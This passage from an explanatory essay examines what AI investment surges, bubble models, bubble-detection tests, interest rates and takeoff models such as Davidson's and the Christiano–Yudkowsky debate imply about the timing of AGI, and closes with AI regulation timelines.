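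This works only if the wages that AI capital saves exceed the cost of its wear, which is harder with chips that last six years than with railways. The rich must also save more as their wealth grows; otherwise the economy can settle at only one level. Caballero chose his numbers for illustration, so they can't be used to locate the threshold or to tell whether AI is near it. Useful equipment left over from a boom does not confirm the theory either, since the fiber of the 1990s was still useful a decade later simply because glass lasts.

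*General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026) describes a bubble in which investors make no mistakes. They know that shares cost more than their future dividends are worth, which is how the paper defines a bubble, and that the bubble will burst. They buy because they expect to sell to the next generation. This works only if nobody knows when the crash will come. If everyone knew the date, nobody would buy just before it. Anyone who bought earlier would then have no one to sell to, so they wouldn't buy either, and the bubble could never form.

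In the simplest version, young people always put the same share of their income into the stock market. If their incomes double while dividends stay the same, share prices double relative to dividends. In Hirano and colleagues' model, this happens because a new technology at first helps knowledge-intensive work much more than other work. High share prices also increase what founders earn by selling shares in new companies, which draws skilled people into research, and their discoveries remain useful after the crash. The bubble ends when the technology begins to help both kinds of work equally, but the model does not determine when that happens.

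The result holds only if people are unusually tolerant of risk, with the measure g below 1. Pástor and Veronesi's model requires g to be above 1, and their main version sets it at 4, so the two models cannot describe the same investors. In Hirano and colleagues' model, the economy also contracts sharply when the bubble bursts, but US productivity growth sped up after 2002, which fits Pástor and Veronesi's model much better.

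### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies something that an observer could look for, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Risk spreads to the whole economy | Share prices fall while the new companies' profits are still rising |
| Race for one prize | Rivals duplicate each other's capacity, and a company's shares fall when it announces more spending |
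| Herding | Investors build although their own private evidence is unfavorable |
| Disagreement | Trading is very heavy, and prices are highest where short selling is hardest |
| Installation and deployment | New regulation and decades of broad growth follow a crash |
| Overvaluation with a lasting result | Interest rates rise during the boom and later settle below their old level |
| Rational bubble | Share prices outgrow dividends for years, then fall together with output |

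For telecoms, the evidence best supports races and herding, since companies built duplicate fiber routes and some engineers kept their doubts about traffic growth to themselves. The evidence on AI is less clear. The fall in Alphabet's shares in October 2026 fits the race explanation, but it could also reflect slower growth in search. Caballero cites a finding by Andrews and Farboodi (2025) that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI releases. This fits his prediction that interest rates eventually fall, though fear of weaker growth could also lower yields.

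### Why price tests cannot settle the question

Prices alone cannot show whether a boom was speculative. The most widely used test for speculation, developed by Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, checks for periods when a price rises faster the higher it gets. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas uses it to monitor house prices around the world.

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to simulated stock markets without speculation. A new technology raised dividend growth for some years, then the effect faded, and investors valued all of this correctly. The test should have given a false alarm in 5 percent of these markets. It gave false alarms in 93 percent of them when applied to share prices, and in all of them when applied to prices relative to dividends. Investors who correctly expect several years of faster growth pay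 for it in advance, so an accurate price can accelerate as a speculative one does.

Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of technology. They estimated how much of the change in prices was explained by productivity, investment in information technology, and patents, and tested only the remainder for a bubble. For the internet boom, the usual test signalled a bubble in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. The adjusted test signalled one only from December 1999 to March 2000. For AI shares between 2020 and 2025, the adjusted test found no sign of a bubble in the market as a whole, but it did find signs of one in Tesla and Apple.

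The test's failure to detect speculation in AI shares is weaker evidence than its detection of speculation in internet shares. High share prices encourage companies to buy computers and file patents, so adjusting for technology also removes part of any speculation. Speculation that is still detectable after the adjustment is therefore informative, but finding none does not prove that prices are sound. Chen and colleagues also found that the relation between technology and prices had shifted during both periods, which makes the adjustment less reliable. The risk of mistaking speculation for technology is particularly serious for AI, because companies are investing so much in data centers. If speculative money is funding some of those data centers, the adjusted test will count them as real technological progress.

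## What a surge of investment says about timing

Tests on share prices often wrongly classify a real technology as speculation, so some forecasters look instead at what companies spend and what lenders charge. A surge of investment may be a sign that a technology is near. It may also make the technology arrive sooner, because the money pays for research and equipment. These two possibilities are easy to confuse.

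### How far a surge should move an estimate

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 30 percent chance of being near, meaning that it will come into wide use within ten years. Investment then surges. The forecaster believes a surge has an 80 percent chance of happening if the technology is near and a 20 percent chance if it is not. Out of 1,000 technologies like this one, 300 would be near, and 240 of those would have a surge. Of the other 700, 140 would also have a surge. Near technologies would account for 240 of the 380 surges, so the forecaster should raise the estimate from 30 to 63 percent.

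Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step. The odds after the surge are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two chances. The odds start at 3 to 7 and the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so the odds become 12 to 7, or 63 percent. Because only the ratio matters, the answer would be the same if surges were half as common for both kinds of technology.

Premature booms reduce the ratio. The table varies only how often investment surges too early, while the starting point stays at 30 percent and the chance of a surge when the technology is near stays at 80 percent.

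| Chance of a surge if the technology is not near | Estimate after a surge | Estimate if no surge comes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 8% |
| 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |

Self-driving cars in 2016 show that the first column is well above zero. Nobody has measured it, because lists of technologies leave out most of the ones that never worked. Someone who had read only about the successes would estimate it far too low and trust surges too much.

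A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. If the 30 percent already reflects the product launches and test results that persuaded investors, the surge adds only information that investors have and the forecaster lacks, such as the size of customers' contracts. Counting each investor separately compounds the error. Five companies have sharply increased their investment in AI, and multiplying the odds by 4 for each would turn 30 percent into 99.8 percent. That is absurd, because the five watch the same products and fear losing customers to each other.

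A surge of investment is probably weak evidence that AGI is near, because companies have reason to build data centers for today's models either way. Suppose a surge like the present one had a 90 percent chance of happening if AGI were near and a 70 percent chance if it were not. An estimate of 30 percent that AGI is near would then rise only to 36 percent. A crash would probably be weak evidence in the other direction. If it had a 40 percent chance of happening with AGI near and a 60 percent chance otherwise, it would lower the estimate from 30 percent to 22 percent. The share-price falls of late 2026 should lower it by less, since most reports attributed them to politics, financing and revenue.

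### What AI spending implies if managers are right

Wachter and Wachter assume that managers know what they are doing, and use the spending to estimate how much more productive AI must have become to justify it.

The five largest builders of data centers spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, they owned $620 billion of it. In the model, when the AI sector becomes m times as productive, companies want m times as much equipment. Expanding the stock that far in 2024 and maintaining it until the end of 2027 would cost, in billions of dollars,

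620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m].

The first term covers replacing what wears out in the first year, the second covers the expansion, and the third covers replacing what wears out in the next three years. Wachter and Wachter put total spending over the four years at $2,452 billion, so m is about 2.7.

Almost half of that total is their $1,090 billion estimate for 2027, made before any of the companies had given formal guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched their 2026 forecast of $755 billion, m would be about 2.4. They also assume that companies can expand at once, that investors demand the same return as before, and that the new equipment earns just enough to be worth buying. The last assumption is cautious, because managers who expect large profits must expect a bigger jump.

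A single jump of this size would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth in total by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also describe scenarios in which AI adds as much as 58 points, but these assume a 50 percent chance of another equally large jump in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and did not derive it from the spending figures. So even if managers are right about everything, their spending implies only that they expect a very valuable version of what they already sell, not that they expect AGI.

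Managers could also be wrong. If customers do not want much more AI, the data centers will lose money, share prices will fall, and some companies may default on their debts. Investment would then shrink, and the predicted growth would not happen. The same method would have failed badly in 2000, when telecom companies were building for much faster growth in traffic than actually occurred. It would have turned their error into a forecast of higher productivity.

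The calculation could also be wrong if companies are in a race, since several may each be building for the same customers. Wachter and Wachter tested this by treating every company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. They point out that the jump is large even for single companies. But AI can hardly be three times as useful to Oracle as to Amazon. Oracle started from only $5 billion of spending in 2022 and is probably trying to take business from larger rivals. That can justify a lot of building at one company without any gain in productivity across the industry.

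The error could also run the other way. Cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, would invest less than the technology justified.

### What interest rates imply

Managers of AI companies are an unusual group, and some of them have staked their careers on the technology. Long-term interest rates depend on the beliefs of far more people. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that these rates should rise if people expect AI to transform the world soon. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what is known.) People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and even less if they expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases they save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up.

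In the simplest textbook version,

r = d + p + a × g

where r is the interest rate after inflation, d measures impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and a measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If d is 1 percent, g is 2 percent, a is 1 and nobody expects extinction, the interest rate is 3 percent. Expected growth of 10 percent would raise it to 11 percent. A 3 percent yearly chance of extinction, with ordinary growth, would raise it to 6.

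Because interest rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low when they wrote, Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong about it. Their *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) sets out the theory more formally, and a later version found that countries with faster expected growth tend to have higher medium-term interest rates. Earlier studies, many using short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative link. By May 2026 the US government was paying 2.7 percent above inflation on thirty-year bonds, still far below what the formula gives for growth of 10 percent. That March, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

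Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, such as government borrowing. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), therefore looked at how rates changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On the simple theory, an impressive new model should push long-term rates up. Instead, rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some lengths of loan, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

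Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The fall in rates was clear only around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. This makes coincidence less likely, as does the fact that no two or three releases account for the result. Still, many of the thirty six-week periods overlap, since together they contain more trading days than the whole three years did. They used a regression to separate the effects of overlapping releases and applied tests designed for small samples, but much other news also reached the bond market in those weeks.

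If the formula is right and a = 2, the average release either made investors expect yearly growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower or made them think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was slightly less likely. Both readings are odd because the releases were good news about AI progress. Economists have offered several other readings.

Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI makes some people much richer and others poorer. The winners mostly own shares. The people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income, so they save more. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate in his model falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron also question whether falling rates mean lower expected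 growth. They suggest AI would improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer and its borrowing cheaper.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which a company keeps to itself. Rates rose around releases of open models and fell around releases of closed ones. This fits Maresca's explanation fairly well, because the benefits of a model that anyone can run should spread more widely. It fits the explanation based on government finances less well, unless closed models bring in more tax.

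Interest rates are a poor way to judge how near AGI is. In 2023, low rates looked like evidence that it was not near, but economists have since shown that rates could rise, fall or hardly move as AGI approaches. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7 percent a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, because people facing so much uncertainty save more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi do show that something about new AI models matters to people trading assets with no direct link to AI. That counts against the idea that only a few technology investors take AI seriously.

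### The wake-up in Davidson's model

Whether the money brings AGI nearer depends on what it buys. Davidson (2023) tried to work this out for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He measured progress by the "effective compute" used to train the largest model, which is the product of the software's efficiency, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Money increases spending directly and improves the other two by paying for research.

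Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's value once it could readily do 6 percent of the world's mental work, measured by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably hand the work over within a year if they made it a priority. In his model, after the wake-up, spending on chip research grows by 17 percent a year instead of 4, and the number of people improving AI software grows by 25 percent instead of 20. The share of the world's computing that goes into the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit.

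The wake-up resembles the claim that large investment follows a demonstration, but it isn't evidence for that claim because Davidson assumed it, and he acknowledged that he had not modeled investors' incentives. His results are more useful for judging what the money can do. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 percent of mental work to AI that could do all of it. With his preferred numbers, it took about twelve years with human investment alone, and about five when AI also did a growing share of the research and made the economy larger. If his model is right, the money matters most for getting AI to the point where it can speed up its own development.

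Davidson guessed that the wake-up would come around 2034, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, who called that date "way too conservative" when he wrote about the model on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. Alexander was right. Davidson expected world spending on AI computing to double about every three years, or rise 2.5-fold in four years, but the capital expenditure of the five largest builders rose fivefold between 2022 and 2026.

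Investors may also have moved before the technology reached the level Davidson had set. He valued 20 percent of the world's mental work at about $10 trillion a year, so 6 percent would be worth about $3 trillion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025, when spending had already surged. These figures are not quite comparable, because Davidson was counting work that AI could do, whether or not anyone had yet paid for it. Either AI's abilities were far ahead of its sales or investors moved early, and probably both were true. Alexander also doubted that investors would wake up at a single moment, and the gradual climb in spending from 2024 supports him.

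*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates how much investors ought to spend rather than assuming when they will recognize the technology's potential. In the model, a single planner chooses all investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The planner knows exactly how much computing it takes to automate each kind of work, and pays extra to build quickly.

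With these assumptions, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, about 65 times what the five companies spent in 2025. Epoch AI itself calls the result dubious. The planner faces no technical risk and no rivals who might copy the results. Real investors face both, so they build some capacity, see what it earns and decide again. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers did not believe he was serious. GATE's optional version with uncertainty should produce more moderate spending, though part of the gap between the model's result and actual investment may arise because the model overestimates what computing can do.

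### How fast money can buy progress

A company can rent a little more computing within days, but if it wants a great deal more, it has to wait for somebody to build it. Epoch AI estimated how long expansions of different sizes take.

| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
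| Build a data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of delay, so investors also take longer to find out whether the last step paid off. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025 and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030, but Epoch AI expects the delays to push this back to around 2035.

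There are exceptions, such as the data center with 100,000 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days. Epoch AI expected growth to slow soon, but the five companies' spending then doubled in 2026. Spending is only the first step, though, and Microsoft had data centers running late that autumn, which is the kind of delay Epoch AI had in mind.

Adding researchers speeds up a field less than proportionally, because some research has to happen in order. A team cannot study the results of a three-month training run after one month, however many people it hires. If doubling the number of researchers makes a field advance 1.6 times as fast, then ten times as many would make it advance less than five times as fast. Davidson found that the size of this penalty was among the assumptions that most affected his results. In Alexander's version of the model, a severe enough penalty prevented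 any explosion in progress, even with 100 million AI researchers.

New spending also takes time to speed up progress in an old field. Davidson assumed that chips improve in line with cumulative spending on chip research. If the growth rate of yearly spending suddenly rose from 5 to 17 percent, the cumulative total would still take about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10 percent, because decades of earlier spending make up most of it.

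Finally, spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. The five companies' capital expenditure was about 2.5 percent of US GDP in 2026. If it kept doubling, it would reach 5 percent in 2027 and 10 percent in 2028, well above the 7.3 percent that Britain put into railways at the peak of the mania. Davidson capped spending on the largest training run at about 1 percent of world GDP. He estimated that effective compute grows about fivefold a year while companies can keep raising the share of the world's chips they devote to their biggest models, and about 2.5-fold a year once they cannot.

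A surge of investment affects forecasts of when AGI will come, as well as whether it will. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute has a 20 percent chance of being enough for AGI. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is about 14 percent, compared with about 9 percent if it grows 2.5-fold. A surge therefore raises the chance of AGI in each year it lasts. If AGI has not arrived when spending levels off, the remaining wait is likely to be longer than the pace of the boom years would suggest, unless AI is doing much of the research by then.

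### Christiano against Yudkowsky

This assumes that AGI will come from the companies that spend the most. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about this in a series of exchanges in late 2021. Christiano expected heavy, visible investment in AI for years before AGI. Yudkowsky thought that AGI could come from a prototype that few people had noticed and that had never earned much money.

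Christiano's best argument is that competition would keep anyone from getting far ahead with one clever idea. If AGI would be enormously valuable, a slightly worse version would be very valuable too, and somebody would build it first to make money. The profits would attract more companies, which would find the easy improvements. He thinks large jumps do happen, but mostly in fields that few people work on. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also proposed a test, predicting that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double.

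Yudkowsky replied that steady progress in a technology can produce a sudden change in what it does. A nuclear reaction dies down if each fission causes 0.999 others on average, but keeps growing if each causes 1.001. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but less than a tenth of our technology. He thought AI might cross a similar threshold when it became able to improve itself. Investors would get little warning, because regulation would keep weaker systems from earning much, and a system just below the threshold might not look valuable at all.

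The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks. As Christiano pointed out, evolution did not select for scientific ability, so apes could easily have gone without a small change that would have made them much better at science. AI companies are looking for such changes. The reactor is a better example, because a feedback loop can have a threshold however hard people are looking for it. But Christiano could answer that an AI that doubled the speed of research in a year would come before one that did so in a day, and that people would notice the slower one.

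AI investment since 2021 has mostly grown as Christiano expected. In September 2021, he said that the world was spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and that he expected the figure to reach trillions before AGI. Yudkowsky called that picture "pretty darn prohibited" by his own model. Spending has since risen a great deal, though it has not reached trillions a year and much of it goes on buildings rather than research. The most capable models have come from the most crowded part of the field, and each generation found paying customers before the next one appeared.

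Yudkowsky predicted the speed of progress better than Christiano. In the same period, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, this should double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's, a modest change. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also show how much a new training method can do. But the idea came from one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, not an overlooked group, and rivals caught up within months.

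None of this settles the dispute, which is about what happens at the very end. Yudkowsky never denied that companies might make useful products along the way. He could still be right that the last step will be cheap and sudden, even after a trillion dollars of investment in other methods. Christiano gave Yudkowsky's side about a one in three chance.

### Using the signal

To learn from a surge, a forecaster should write down in advance how likely it would be if AGI were near and how likely if AGI were far away. Otherwise almost any amount of spending can seem to confirm what the forecaster already believed. What the money is for also matters. A data center full of chips that paying customers have already reserved is weak evidence about AGI. Investors who put billions into a company without a product, as they did with Safe Superintelligence, reveal more about their hopes, though the sums are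 much smaller.

Spending is a better guide to how much computing capacity companies will have. Because large data centers take one to three years to build, the money committed in 2026 largely determines what will be running in 2028. A crash would take a similar time to have its full effect on capacity, and creditors would probably keep most of the finished buildings in use under new owners.

The people who write safety rules have less time than this suggests. AI spending surged within three years of ChatGPT's release. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, without specific rules for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Legislators added those rules later, and the rules began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. Legislators who wait for a surge before starting will also face companies that have borrowed heavily and need the revenue.

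One remedy is to agree beforehand on rules that take effect when a model passes a certain test or a developer uses a certain amount of computing. If Christiano is right, this should work fairly well, because companies will build large, visible data centers first, and governments will be able to test models somewhat less capable than humans before they have to deal with more capable ones. If Yudkowsky is right, the precautions have to be ready before anyone sees a warning, and a computing threshold may miss the model it was meant to catch. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though regulators can also designate models trained with fewer. DeepSeek used less than half the threshold amount to train the base of its reasoning model, which rivaled o1.
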